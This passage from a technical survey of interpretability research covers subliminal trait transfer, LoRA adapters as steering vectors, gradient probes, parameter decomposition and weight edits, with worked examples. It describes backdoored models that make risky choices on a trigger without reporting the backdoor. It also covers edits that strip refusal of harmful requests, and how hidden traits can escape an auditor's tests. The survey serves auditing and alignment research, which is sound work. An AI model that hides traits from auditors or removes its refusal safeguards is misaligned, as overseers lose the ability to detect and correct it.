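That conclusion now looks too strong. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA rank. With 10,000 examples, the cat preference transferred at low ranks, but not at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning at any learning rate tried. With 250,000 examples, preferences for owls and dogs transferred at every LoRA rank, and as the dataset grew to a million examples, full fine-tuning approached the same level.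 Low-rank training therefore seems to need less data, but subliminal learning isn't limited to it. These results also count against Nief and colleagues' description of subliminal learning as a LoRA artifact.

Part of the earlier failure may come from the data that Blank and colleagues released. They used the same random seed for each of roughly 30,000 requests, which made the number sequences less varied. According to Feng, the first number in each reply had an entropy of 6.7 bits, as if the model were choosing evenly among about 100 numbers. In fresh data, the entropy was 9.6 bits, equivalent to about 780 numbers.

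Feng's experiments also show how a behavioural test can miss a trait. In one run with full fine-tuning, the student almost never named cats during the first thousand steps, and then the rate jumped. The probability of "cat" had been rising smoothly from the start, but the sampling method excluded unlikely words, so "cat" could not appear until its probability was high enough. An auditor testing a direction should therefore measure probabilities as well as count answers, or she may miss a small effect.

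The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects whether the preference is transmitted. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Blank and colleagues transmitted the preference with Adam but not with SGD, even when both reached a similar training loss.

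Blank and colleagues traced SGD's failure to a small fraction of LoRA weights with very large gradients, which dominate the updates and obscure the signal along v_teacher. To check this, they ran SGD with fixed per-weight step sizes taken from Adam. They kept only the smallest 10 per cent of these step sizes, which belong to the weights with the largest gradients, and gave all the other weights one common step size. The preference still transferred. It also transferred when they froze the weights with the largest gradients and trained only the rest. Adam therefore seems to help mainly by limiting those few weights, although Blank and colleagues cannot fully explain why this is necessary. Another group got SGD to work by tuning its settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

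### Does an adapter act as a constant vector?

A steering vector is the same for every input, whereas a weight change multiplies the input and could produce a different output each time. If an adapter's output hardly varies, one steering vector might do the same job. Gröger and colleagues measured this on ordinary LoRA adapters. Let a(x) = ΔW x be what the adapter adds to a matrix's output for input x, and let ā be its average over inputs. The constant part's share of the total is

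|ā|² / average of |a(x)|²

If an adapter adds (3, 1) for one input and (3, −1) for another, the constant part of what it adds is the average, (3, 0). The average has a squared length of 9 and each addition has a squared length of 10, so the constant part accounts for 90 per cent of the squared length.

Across nine behaviours and 18 models, the share averaged 89 per cent, with a median of 96 per cent. It was lowest, at 66 per cent, in a small Gemma model without chat training. Low rank does not explain the result, because the median was 98 per cent for updates without a rank limit. In a second set of 17 tasks, the share was above 99 per cent in the earliest layers and fell to between 84 and 92 per cent in the last ones, depending on the kind of matrix. These figures measure size, so a small part of an update that varies with the input could still strongly affect the behaviour.

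In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether the constant part is enough to produce the behaviour. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts scattered across the training data and absent from the prompt. For example, they trained Gemma 3 12B on distances between "City 12345" and real cities, then asked it to name City 12345. In other tasks, the model had to describe a function after seeing only its inputs and outputs, or recognise its own taste for risk after training on risky choices.

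In one experiment, a rank-64 adapter was trained on one MLP matrix in a single layer, and the vector it added to the output was recorded at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs among these 40 vectors had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value. Although the adapter could have used 64 directions, it moved the output almost entirely along one line. Absolute values hide the sign, so the adapter may push in opposite directions at different tokens, which a constant vector cannot do.

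Wang and colleagues then averaged the adapter's additions and used the result as a steering vector. On the function task, this worked in early layers but less reliably than the adapter. Steering vectors they trained directly on the same data matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except the backdoor task below. For cities and functions, they added the same vector each time, but only at the codename, such as "City 12345".

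The logit lens also gave a readable result for the safe-choice vector, whose top words included "cautious", "cautions", several words for reduction, and "clarinet". Vectors for the other tasks worked but showed no clear meaning, so a direction can pass a sufficiency test even when the logit lens doesn't reveal what it encodes. Separate training runs also produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another, so a working vector may not be the only one.

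More surprisingly, a constant vector produced conditional behaviour in the backdoor task. The model had to make risky choices when the prompt contained a trigger and safe choices otherwise. Wang and colleagues added the same vector at the last token every time, and the model still chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind.

The vector may work through attention. It changes the last token's query, which determines how strongly that token attends to each earlier one. If the new query matches the trigger's key, attention carries information from the trigger to the last token and makes a risky choice more likely. Without a trigger, there is no such key to match. When Wang and colleagues restored the base model's queries at the last token in every layer, the trigger stopped working, as this explanation predicts. They consider the evidence preliminary. The out-of-context part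 of the task was for the model to report that it had a backdoor, and neither the vector nor the adapter made it do so.

A vector's effect can also depend heavily on its position in the prompt. Nief and colleagues switched their students' adapters on and off at individual tokens. The student kept most of its animal preference when the adapters were active only at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt, and lost nearly all of it when they were active everywhere else. Most of the effect came from the MLPs in the first half of the model. The dependence on "Qwen" explains why changing the system prompt can hide the preference, even if the adapter adds much the same vector at every token.

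Nief and colleagues also kept only the strongest singular direction of each adapter matrix, which preserved most of the effect at ranks below 64. This still leaves one direction per matrix rather than one for the whole model. They caution that adapters at different tokens may interfere with one another, so another group of tokens might be able to carry the preference despite the weak result without "Qwen".

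### Probing with a training step

In the tests so far, the experimenter perturbs a model and observes its behaviour. A gradient probe instead estimates which way a small amount of training would move the model. The experimenter computes the gradient of the loss on one example and compares the resulting update with a known trait direction, without needing to apply the update.

Suppose the weight vector for flattery points along (1, 0, 0), and one training step on a new example would change the weights in proportion to (0.2, 0.1, −0.2). This update has length 0.3, so its cosine with the flattery direction is 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67. The cosine is positive, so training on the example should make the model more flattering. A negative cosine would suggest that training would make the model less flattering.

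In an online discussion of contrastive weight steering, one reader proposed a way to test whether a model's own answers express a trait such as "evil" without a person having to read and judge them. The model writes an answer, and the experimenter treats it as a training example and computes its gradient. The cosine between that gradient and a weight vector for "evil" would indicate whether the answer expresses the trait.

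The person who replied thought a gradient from one example might be too noisy. Training often works with several small steps but fails with one large step on the same data, so the first gradient may not point towards where training ends up. They also ran a quick experiment, training a small Qwen model with LoRA on one batch for several steps and comparing the weights along the way. The cosines were high for vectors with thousands of entries, but lower than expected. They had low confidence in their doubt and still considered the idea worth trying.

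Chen, Ding and colleagues ran a more careful test in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), although they studied steering vectors rather than weights. They trained a vector v that makes a model name a particular animal, limited its length and added it throughout most of the model while the model wrote number sequences. A student then had to recover v from those numbers, starting with a vector of zeros and adjusting only that vector. Because they knew v, they could measure how close the student's vector came to it.

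The first gradient had a low cosine with v, even when averaged over a large dataset. Giving the student the teacher's full probabilities for every next token (soft labels), instead of only the token the teacher had chosen (a hard label), removes the randomness of sampling but barely changed the first gradient. Noise therefore could not be the main reason for the low cosine.

They explain the error with the Fisher matrix, F, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the activations move in each direction. Some directions strongly affect the numbers a model predicts, and others hardly affect them at all. For a short vector v, the first update is approximately

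−g ≈ F v

where g is the gradient. The update therefore exaggerates the parts of v that affect number predictions and shrinks the rest.

Suppose v = (3, 4), and F multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 0.1. The update is proportional to (3, 0.4), whose cosine with v is only 0.70. More data would improve the estimate of (3, 0.4) but would not restore the missing part of the second entry.

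Fisher whitening corrects this by dividing each component by a power of the corresponding multiplier. Chen and colleagues used

estimate = (F + γI)^(−α/2) (−g)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The setting α controls the strength of the correction. With α = 1, it divides by the square root of each multiplier, which is the usual meaning of whitening, and with α = 2 it divides by the whole multiplier. The setting γ prevents division by very small numbers. In the example, α = 2 and γ = 0 give back (3, 4) exactly. With γ = 0.1, the estimate is (3/1.1, 0.4/0.2) ≈ (2.7, 2), and its cosine with v is 0.96.

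The exact answer is fragile, even though it looks better. Dividing by 0.1 would turn an error of 0.1 in the second entry of the gradient into an error of 1. With γ = 0.1, the error would be only 0.5.

Whitening greatly improved the cosine for all five animals tested, which is good evidence that the Fisher matrix explains much of the distortion. But Chen and colleagues chose α and γ separately for each animal by checking which values gave the closest match to the true vector. An auditor looking for an unknown direction could not do that, so the results show how well whitening can work under ideal conditions. Even then, it did worse than ordinary training with many steps.

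Many steps help because training gradually makes the same correction. With step size η, training on soft labels recovers a share of each component equal to

1 − (1 − ηλ)^k

after k steps, where λ is the multiplier for that component. In the example, let η be 0.5. After ten steps, training has recovered 99.9 per cent of the first entry and 40 per cent of the second. After 50 steps, it has recovered 92 per cent of the second. Chen and colleagues saw the predicted order in Qwen, using soft labels from only 500 number sequences. After 10,000 steps, recovery was 99 per cent for the group of directions with the largest multipliers and 77 per cent for the group with the smallest.

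With hard labels, further training also amplifies the sampling noise. On 500 sequences, the error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose to 2.8 by step 1,000, on a scale where an untrained vector of zeros has an error of 1. The error was lowest after 190 steps with 1,000 sequences and after 330 steps with 2,000. This may be why Feng's students learned less from repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times than from seeing 25,800 examples twice. Repeated examples carry the same noise each time, so they don't help average it out as new ones do.

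A low cosine in the proposed gradient probe is therefore weak evidence that an example is unrelated to the trait. An auditor who already has a candidate direction v could compare the gradient with Fv instead of v, which avoids dividing by small multipliers. Chen and colleagues did not test this as an auditing method, and it would be much harder for weights than for their steering vectors, which have only 3,584 entries. A full Fisher matrix has one row and one column for every entry, so a model with billions of weights would need an approximation.

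### Perturbing the weights piece by piece

A perturbation test on the weights requires dividing them into parts that can be switched off. Singular vectors are one choice, but they are always perpendicular, and their definition doesn't ensure that each has a separate function. Parameter decomposition instead uses optimisation to search for parts that the model needs on some inputs but not on others.

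The simplest version multiplies individual weights by numbers between 0 and 1, called masks, to find the weights responsible for a task. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that this favours explanations in terms of single weights or neurons. Some methods also require a dataset that defines the task. The paper's own method needs no predefined task and searches for parts that can combine many weights. But it took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings, so in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed a version that needs less compute and tests random combinations of masks.

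Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this to a complete language model, although a small one with 67 million parameters and four layers. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 terms, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term has an input direction v and an output direction u, as in a singular value decomposition. But the directions of different terms need not be perpendicular, and there can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns.

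A second network estimates how much the model needs each subcomponent at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0.3, multiplying that subcomponent by any number from 0.3 to 1 shouldn't change the model's predictions much. If it is 0, removing the subcomponent partly or completely shouldn't change them much either. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the estimates together, so that the predictions stay nearly the same under these changes while the model needs as few subcomponents as possible.

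Removing all the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents at once can hide their individual effects. Suppose one adds 5 to the score of the next token and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone shifts it by 5, so neither is unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore test many combinations. They choose some at random and others adversarially, using gradient steps to find the combination that damages the predictions most.

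The finished decomposition had about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed about 205 at a typical token. The subcomponents tended to respond to recognisable kinds of text. Replacing the model with its decomposition cost some accuracy, however:

| Version of the model | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 |
| Unneeded subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 |
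| All subcomponents with an estimate of 0 removed | 2.94 |

The last figure roughly matches the original model's performance after 12 per cent of its training computation. Adversarial masks did far more damage. When the search for a harmful combination ran for 20 steps, the output still somewhat resembled the original model's, but after 160 steps it no longer did. Some subcomponents that the method classifies as unnecessary can therefore still change the output in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete resistance to such attacks would be desirable, but they say the decomposition is not robust to the longer searches.

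To test whether they could control the model, they edited its weights by hand. They took a subcomponent that responds to the beginning of an emoticon and pointed its output towards the letter "o", which made the model predict surprised faces.

A later experiment on the same model changed only one number, the strength of a subcomponent labelled as German. Reversing its sign, which took as few as four German training tokens, reduced the model's predictions of German text to chance with little effect on English. LoRA adapters needed 32 tokens. The comparison favours the decomposition because it had already used a large amount of German text to find and label the subcomponent.

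The training objective protected only English, and the adapters often damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well as German. An edit to 16 subcomponents, most of them labelled as relating to foreign languages in general, did the same. Changing only the German subcomponent left French and Spanish almost intact but still damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent wasn't purely German. The labels therefore helped to predict which languages an edit would damage, but not reliably enough to replace testing.

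Such side effects can occur when one subcomponent takes part in two unrelated computations. Bushnaq and colleagues found some that took part in one computation when the input pointed along v and in another when it pointed against v. Rescaling one of these subcomponents would change both computations, so an auditor who weakened it to reduce flattery might also damage the other computation, which she had no reason to check.

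## When does steering activations equal changing weights?

Some steering methods have exactly the same effect as a weight edit on every input, so results about one also apply to the other. Other methods match a weight edit only approximately, or only on some inputs.

### Two exact cases

Consider a linear step, which multiplies its input x by a matrix W and may also add a fixed vector c, called the bias. If we steer its output by adding βv, we get

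(Wx + c) + βv = Wx + (c + βv)

The right-hand side is the same step with a different bias, so steering with a constant vector amounts to changing the bias, as Xu, Wu and colleagues point out in *Why Steering Works* (2026). This also holds for steering the residual stream, because each component that writes to the stream adds its output directly to it.

Steering matches a change to a bias exactly only if the vector is added at every token, because a bias applies at every token. A vector added only to the last token of the prompt, as in Frising and Balcells' experiments, has no exact counterpart in the weights.

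Many models, including Llama, have no bias in their writers. Changing W cannot replace a bias, because ΔWx doubles when x doubles and so cannot add the same vector for every input. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) therefore say in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that constant steering cannot be absorbed into the weights. This is true if only the matrix can change, but anyone who can change the model's code can add a bias.

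Ablation doesn't need a bias. Let d be a trait direction of length 1, and let dᵀ be the same vector written as a row. Ablating d from an output Wx subtracts d(dᵀWx), which leaves

Wx − ddᵀWx = (W − ddᵀW)x

Replacing W once with W − ddᵀW therefore has the same effect as ablating d from this output every time the model runs. For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let d = (0.6, 0.8). Then dᵀW is (3, 2), and the edited matrix has the rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). For the input (1, 0), the original output is (1, 3), and its projection onto d is 3. Subtracting 3d leaves (−0.8, 0.6), and the edited matrix gives the same output.

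The edit removes d only from this one matrix's output, and other matrices may still write along d. Constant steering is simpler because adding a vector to one matrix's output adds it to the whole residual stream.

We can also subtract half of ddᵀW, which halves the output along d, or add ddᵀW, which doubles it. These edits rescale the matrix's existing output along d, so unlike constant steering, they cannot introduce a trait where that output is zero.

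### When a rank-1 update acts like a steering vector

A rank-1 update vaᵀ adds v(a · x) to the output, so it matches constant steering only where a · x is the same for every input.

If a = (0, 1, 0), then a · x is 1 for the input (50, 1, 2) and −3 for the input (52, −3, 1). The update adds v to the first output and subtracts 3v from the second, so it could strengthen a trait on one prompt and suppress it on another. If a = (0.02, 0, 0), the values for the same inputs are 1 and 1.04, and the update is almost the same as steering with v. By the measure that Gröger and colleagues applied to trained adapters, the constant part accounts for 20 per cent of the first update's effect and over 99.9 per cent of the second's.

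The second choice works because the first entry is large and barely changes. A commenter on an online forum observed that language models consistently have directions like this, in which activations are much larger than in other directions and nearly the same for all inputs. If a points along one of them, a · x stays within about 6 per cent of 1, so someone can write a steering vector into a LoRA adapter without training. The commenter considered the result basically equivalent to steering, but worse. The observation is informal, so anyone relying on it should check how constant the direction is in their own model.

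An adapter may act like a constant vector on all of an auditor's test prompts because a · x hardly varies among them. A prompt with a trigger could give a very different value of a · x, and the auditor could not then use the measured steering vector to predict what the adapter does on that prompt.

### Steering that depends on the activation

Constant steering and ablation are both special cases of affine steering, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, obtain such a rule from a quadratic probe, a trait detector whose score includes products of pairs of entries:

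score = xᵀQx + w · x + constant

Here x is the activation to be steered. Moving it along the gradient of the score with strength s gives

x + s(2Qx + w) = (I + 2sQ)x + sw

If x is the output of a linear step, we can get the same result without steering at run time by multiplying that step's matrix and bias by I + 2sQ and then adding sw to the bias. Constant steering is the case where Q = 0, and ablation is the case where Q = ddᵀ, w = 0 and s = −½.

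Zhu and Khalili prove that steering along the gradient of a more complicated smooth probe is never affine, so it cannot be folded into a linear step. They report that their method matched or beat constant steering on truthfulness, refusal and flattery.

An affine edit to activations still has to apply at every token to equal a weight change. In *ReFT* (2024), Wu, Arora and colleagues trained low-rank affine edits and described one version as LoRA applied directly to the activations. But they applied the edits only to the first and last few tokens of the prompt, so ordinary weights could not reproduce them exactly.

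### Where steering has to go to imitate fine-tuning

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines where in a layer steering best reproduces fine-tuning. It compares three places: before the MLP, directly after it, and after the layer has added the MLP's output to the residual stream. The steering is mostly done by a small trained adapter that computes what to add from the activation, rather than by a constant vector.

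A simple MLP computes W₂m, where m = φ(W₁h). The function φ acts on each entry separately. One example is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Let D be the diagonal matrix of φ's slopes at the current input. If we shift the input by a small Δh, the output changes by approximately

W₂DW₁Δh

If we instead make small changes to both weight matrices, it changes by approximately

W₂D(ΔW₁)h + (ΔW₂)m

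The first term has the same form as the effect of steering, with (ΔW₁)h in place of W₁Δh, but the second has no counterpart. Suppose the MLP has one internal unit with value m = 2, and W₂ is the column (1, 0), so the output is (2, 0). Shifting the input can change only m, which keeps the output on the line through the origin and (1, 0). Changing W₂ to (1, 0.5) moves the output to (2, 1), off that line. Steering after the MLP can add the missing (0, 1).

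Real MLPs have more internal units than outputs, so this example exaggerates the problem. If we could choose Δh freely for every input, it could often make up for the second term too. The argument matters mainly for adapters with few parameters, which can't produce an arbitrary Δh for each input.

For a constant vector, the second and third places are equivalent, because adding it before or after the sum gives the same total. For an adapter, the place determines its input. An adapter directly after the MLP receives only the MLP's output, which in one Llama model was 40 to 70 per cent as large as the whole layer's output. An adapter after the sum also receives what came from attention and earlier layers. It can reproduce the effect of a linear adapter placed directly after the MLP, though usually with some error. The error is small if inputs that are similar before the MLP are also similar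 after it.

Adila and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters after every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model's average score on six reasoning and maths tasks was at most 0.9 percentage points below full fine-tuning, although the adapters had at most 0.04 per cent as many parameters as the model. Adding one constant vector per layer, which is equivalent to changing a bias, scored roughly 2 to 5 points below full fine-tuning. None of the tasks measured a trait such as flattery. The derivation also covers only small changes, so it could fail for the strong steering that often produces the clearest traits.

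### What steering and fine-tuning can each express

A small example from Adila and colleagues shows that neither steering nor fine-tuning can always replace the other. Suppose a layer works on single numbers and outputs x + ReLU(x). Fine-tuning may change only the weight on ReLU(x), and steering may only multiply the total. We want the outputs in the last row:

| | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = −2 |
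|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 4 | −2 |
| Fine-tuning: x + αReLU(x) | 2 + 2α | −2 |
| Steering: β(x + ReLU(x)) | 4β | −2β |
| Target | 6 | −4 |

Fine-tuning alone cannot change the second output. Steering alone cannot produce both target outputs, because the first requires β = 1.5 and the second requires β = 2. Combining them works, since halving the weight on ReLU(x) and doubling the total gives 2(x + 0.5 ReLU(x)), which is 6 for x = 2 and −4 for x = −2.

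In general, we can turn a layer x + W₂F(x) into Ax + BF(x) by changing W₂ to A⁻¹B and multiplying the total by A. The printed proof inverts A − I instead of A, which would give 8 instead of 6 in this example. With that corrected, the result holds as long as A has an inverse.

The limit on fine-tuning depends on keeping F fixed. An MLP with two units can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, so fine-tuning all the weights of a wide enough MLP could rescale x as well. The proposition therefore applies only to restricted fine-tuning.

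Training an adapter and a LoRA update together lets a model express more functions, but this has brought little practical benefit so far. It did not help much at first because both tended to learn the same output directions. Adila and colleagues then forced the adapter's output directions to be perpendicular to LoRA's, and they report gains of up to 3.8 per cent over either method alone. That figure appears to come from a test where the combination scored 88.5 and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7. But rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more parameters than the combination, scored 88.4 on the same test. Across nine comparisons with rank-16 LoRA, the combination did better in five, by at most 0.6 points, and worse in three, once by 5 points.

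### Turning a steering vector into many small edits

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a steering vector to decide which parts of the model to edit. Each part is either the output matrix of one attention head or the output weights of one MLP unit.

Let u be the steering vector scaled to length 1. Each part's weights W receive the rank-1 update

ΔW = λukᵀ

where k is Wᵀu scaled to length 1. Substituting for k gives

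ΔW = (λ / |Wᵀu|) uuᵀW

This is the rescaling edit from earlier, with a separate strength for each part. It changes the output most on inputs where a part already writes strongly along u, and it has no effect where the part writes nothing along u. The edited model therefore doesn't behave like the steered one on every input.

The strength λ depends on the cosine between the part's average output and the steering vector. Parts with a cosine close to zero get no edit. With a threshold of 0.3 and a scale chosen so that a cosine of 0.5 gives λ = 1, a cosine of −0.4 gives λ = −0.5 and a cosine of 0.1 gives λ = 0. The edit strengthens parts that push towards the trait and weakens parts that push against it, without training.

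Sun, Yan and colleagues tested three goals, each on two models: refusing harmful requests despite attempts to trick the model, preferring true answers, and reasoning more briefly. When performance on unrelated tasks was equal, the edits beat the strongest steering method by 17.2 per cent on refusals, 9.8 per cent on truthfulness and 12.2 per cent on shortening the reasoning. The comparison somewhat favours the edits, because the researchers searched over three settings for them, while two of the three steering methods used one fixed layer, a third of the way through the model. The best layer varies between models, as the persona vector experiments showed.

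The strongest edits for refusals and truthfulness were in a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread across many MLP units. Sun, Yan and colleagues conclude that the model encodes these behaviours in different kinds of components. The results show where edits can be effective, but only a removal test could show whether the unedited model uses the same components to produce these behaviours.

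### Preference and utility

Strong steering often makes answers worse, and Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether weight updates do the same. For each question, they took one answer with the trait and one without it, and measured the probability p that the model gives to the first and the probability q that it gives to the second. They then computed two scores:

preference = ln(p / q)

utility = ln((p + q) / (1 − p − q))

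Suppose p is 0.06 and q is 0.02. Then the preference is ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and the utility is ln(0.08 / 0.92) ≈ −2.4. If steering changes p to 0.03 and q to 0.002, the preference rises to 2.7 and the utility falls to −3.4. The model now favours the trait more strongly but is less likely to give either answer.

This definition of utility is strict because it counts every other answer as a failure. A steered model would lose utility for writing a good third answer, just as it would for writing nonsense.

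Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and changes to a full MLP matrix in one layer of a Gemma model and a Qwen model. All three produced similar curves. Preference changed roughly linearly at low strength and levelled off at high strength. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as strength moved away from zero in either direction.

They explain this by supposing that the model's normal activations lie in a particular region of activation space. A small push changes the preference while keeping the activation close to that region. A large push moves the activation out of the region, and the later layers no longer process it properly. Formulas based on this idea fitted most of the curves almost perfectly, but the formula for preference has up to nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth curves. The fits also don't directly measure how far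 the activations are from the normal region, so they are weak evidence for the explanation.

Xu and colleagues also developed a training objective called SPLIT. It rewards the model for giving both answers a high probability, which protects utility, and penalises it unless the answer with the trait is more likely by some margin. With this objective, they could compare the three forms of intervention on ten AxBench concepts. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well answers express the concept, follow the instruction and read as fluent text:

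| Intervention | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Mean-difference vector, no training | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Trained vector | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Trained LoRA update | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Trained change to a full matrix | 1.62 | 1.43 |

A trained constant vector did at least as well as the weight updates, with far fewer parameters. This supports the earlier suggestion that some of contrastive weight steering's advantage comes from training. However, the test covered only ten concepts, and making a model write about a concept may be easier than changing a trait that depends on the situation.

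### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

Once a developer has written a steering edit into the weights, later fine-tuning may undo its effect. Glass and colleagues tested this on five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. In one set of experiments, the edit weakened refusals of harmful requests, and in the other it made answers shorter. They then trained all the weights of each edited model on ordinary data, using either example answers or reinforcement learning with a reward model. The averages were:

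| | Before the edit | After the edit | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Training on examples undid 69 per cent of the edit's effect on refusals, although only about one example in a thousand was a refusal. The same training barely changed how often unedited models refused, so the increase in the edited models' refusals was a recovery from the edit. Reinforcement learning had almost no effect on refusals, but it used different data, so the training method may not explain the difference.

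Glass and colleagues suggest that an edit loses its effect when the training data works against it. The results for brevity fit this explanation less well. The three Llama models kept giving shorter answers after training on examples, but one of the other models returned to answers of the original length, even though little in the data favored longer ones.

The edit itself remained almost intact in the weights. On average, 0.4 per cent of the original strength along the edited direction had returned, and no run exceeded 2 per cent. This figure is easy to misread on its own, because fine-tuning changed the weights very little overall. In the models that started refusing again after training on examples, the update along the direction was about 2 per cent as large as the original weights along it, so even an update aimed precisely at reversing the edit could have restored only about 2 per cent.

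The direction of the update is more informative. In the earlier example, the original matrix had dᵀW = (3, 2), which determines how strongly each input makes the matrix write along d. The edit set this row to zero. Fine-tuning would reverse the edit if it added a multiple of (3, 2). If it added (−0.02, 0.03) instead, the matrix would write along d again, but in response to different inputs, because the two rows are perpendicular.

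Glass and colleagues measured the cosine between the original row and the row that fine-tuning added. In the six runs where they had removed the direction completely, it averaged 0.071. That is probably more than chance for rows with thousands of entries, but only about 0.5 per cent of the added row's squared length lay in the direction that would undo the edit. Fine-tuning changed the edited direction 2.9 times as much as random ones on average, but mostly in ways that did not restore the original weights.

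This is a reason not to judge a behaviour from one direction. Suppose a developer removes a flattery direction from a model, and a customer later fine-tunes the model on ordinary conversations. An auditor could compute dᵀW, find that it is still close to zero and conclude that the model no longer flatters. In the refusal experiments, that kind of conclusion would often have been wrong, because the model could recover the behaviour without restoring the original weights along the direction, even though removing the direction had a strong effect.

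It is unknown how the models recovered. Glass and colleagues measured only the attention and MLP writers, so changes to other matrices may have contributed. They also did not remove the direction again after fine-tuning. If doing so had suppressed the recovered refusals, it would have shown that the model was still using the direction, perhaps in response to different inputs. They expect that the refusals would have continued, which would mean the model was using another mechanism. They recommend testing an edited model's behaviour again after any further training.

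## What assumptions do these probes require?

The assumption that a behaviour depends on a single direction can fail. The other methods also have assumptions that can fail, but an auditor can check most of them before relying on a result.

### Is the trait a direction at all?

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features, such as traits, as directions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a weak form, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. Braun considers the strong form almost certainly false for language models. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which small networks represented qualitatively different things at different distances along one line, so that moving further along the line changed what the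 activation represented rather than how strongly it did so.

"The trait is a direction" can also mean several things, and each method needs a different one:

| Property | Needed for |
|---|---|
| Activations with the trait project further along the direction | Detecting the trait |
| The same direction works in other contexts | Using a vector on prompts unlike those it came from |
| A larger projection means a stronger trait | Choosing a steering strength |
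| Directions for different traits are perpendicular | Changing one trait without changing another |

The last three assumptions often fail. Vectors for the same trait can differ a lot between dialogue and narration, and steering harder against altruism sometimes made a model more generous. Braun mentions a case where steering towards positive sentiment made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. An auditor can therefore rely only on the weak form, and has to test each trait separately.

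### Which traits steer unreliably?

Braun looked for signs in the activations that steering would fail, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour of AI assistants. One question, for example, measured a preference for immediate rewards by offering $10 now or $100 after a week. For each dataset, Braun ran Llama 2 7B Chat on 250 questions twice, once with each answer filled in, and took the mean difference in activations between the two answers at layer 13. Braun then added this vector on 500 new questions and measured how much it raised the score of the answer that matched the behaviour, relative to the other answer. Steering lowered this relative score on some questions, and Braun used the share of such questions to measure how unreliable the vector was.

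One predictor was how closely the differences within individual pairs agree in direction. If the differences within two pairs are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosines are only 0.32. The other predictor, d′, measures how well the two groups separate along the steering vector. It is the distance between their average projections divided by the typical standard deviation within a group.

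Higher values of both measures were associated with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Datasets whose pairs agreed also needed fewer pairs to produce a stable vector. For most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs.

The two predictors correlated in Braun's data, but one can be high while the other is low. In the earlier example with casual and formal answers, both pairs differ by exactly (1, 0), so they agree perfectly. But the projections are 1 and 3 with the trait and 0 and 2 without it, which gives a d′ of only 1. The vector would steer well but detect the trait poorly, so both predictors are worth computing.

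Some of the link with the size of the effect may be trivial. Braun did not rescale the vectors, and differences that agree produce a longer average, as (3, 0) and (1, 0) show, so the resulting vector has a stronger effect. Length doesn't so easily explain why steering backfired less often, so that result is more interesting. All of these results come from one layer of a 2023 model choosing between two answers, and the same numbers may not predict success in open conversation.

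### How far does the straight line go?

Steering and weight arithmetic both assume that a trait changes in proportion to the push, at least over some distance. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, write this down as a formal assumption. Let g(h) be a score for how strongly the activation h expresses a trait, and μ the trait direction with length 1. Then for any shift δ within the space of the trait directions and no longer than some limit r,

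g(h + δ) = g(h) + a(μ · δ) + error, where |error| ≤ L|δ|²

Suppose a = 2 and L = 0.1. A shift of length 1 along μ raises the score by 2, give or take 0.1. A shift of length 10 raises it by 20, give or take 10. At length 20 the rise is 40, give or take 40, so the formula no longer guarantees an increase.

Any smooth score follows this formula near a single activation. The assumption is demanding because it requires the same μ and a to work for every typical activation. The paper's theorems also apply the formula to shifts as long as a whole persona vector, and it may not hold that far.

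A further assumption concerns the weights. Ma and colleagues suppose that fine-tuning a model to have a persona moves each activation by

Δh ≈ c(μ · h)μ

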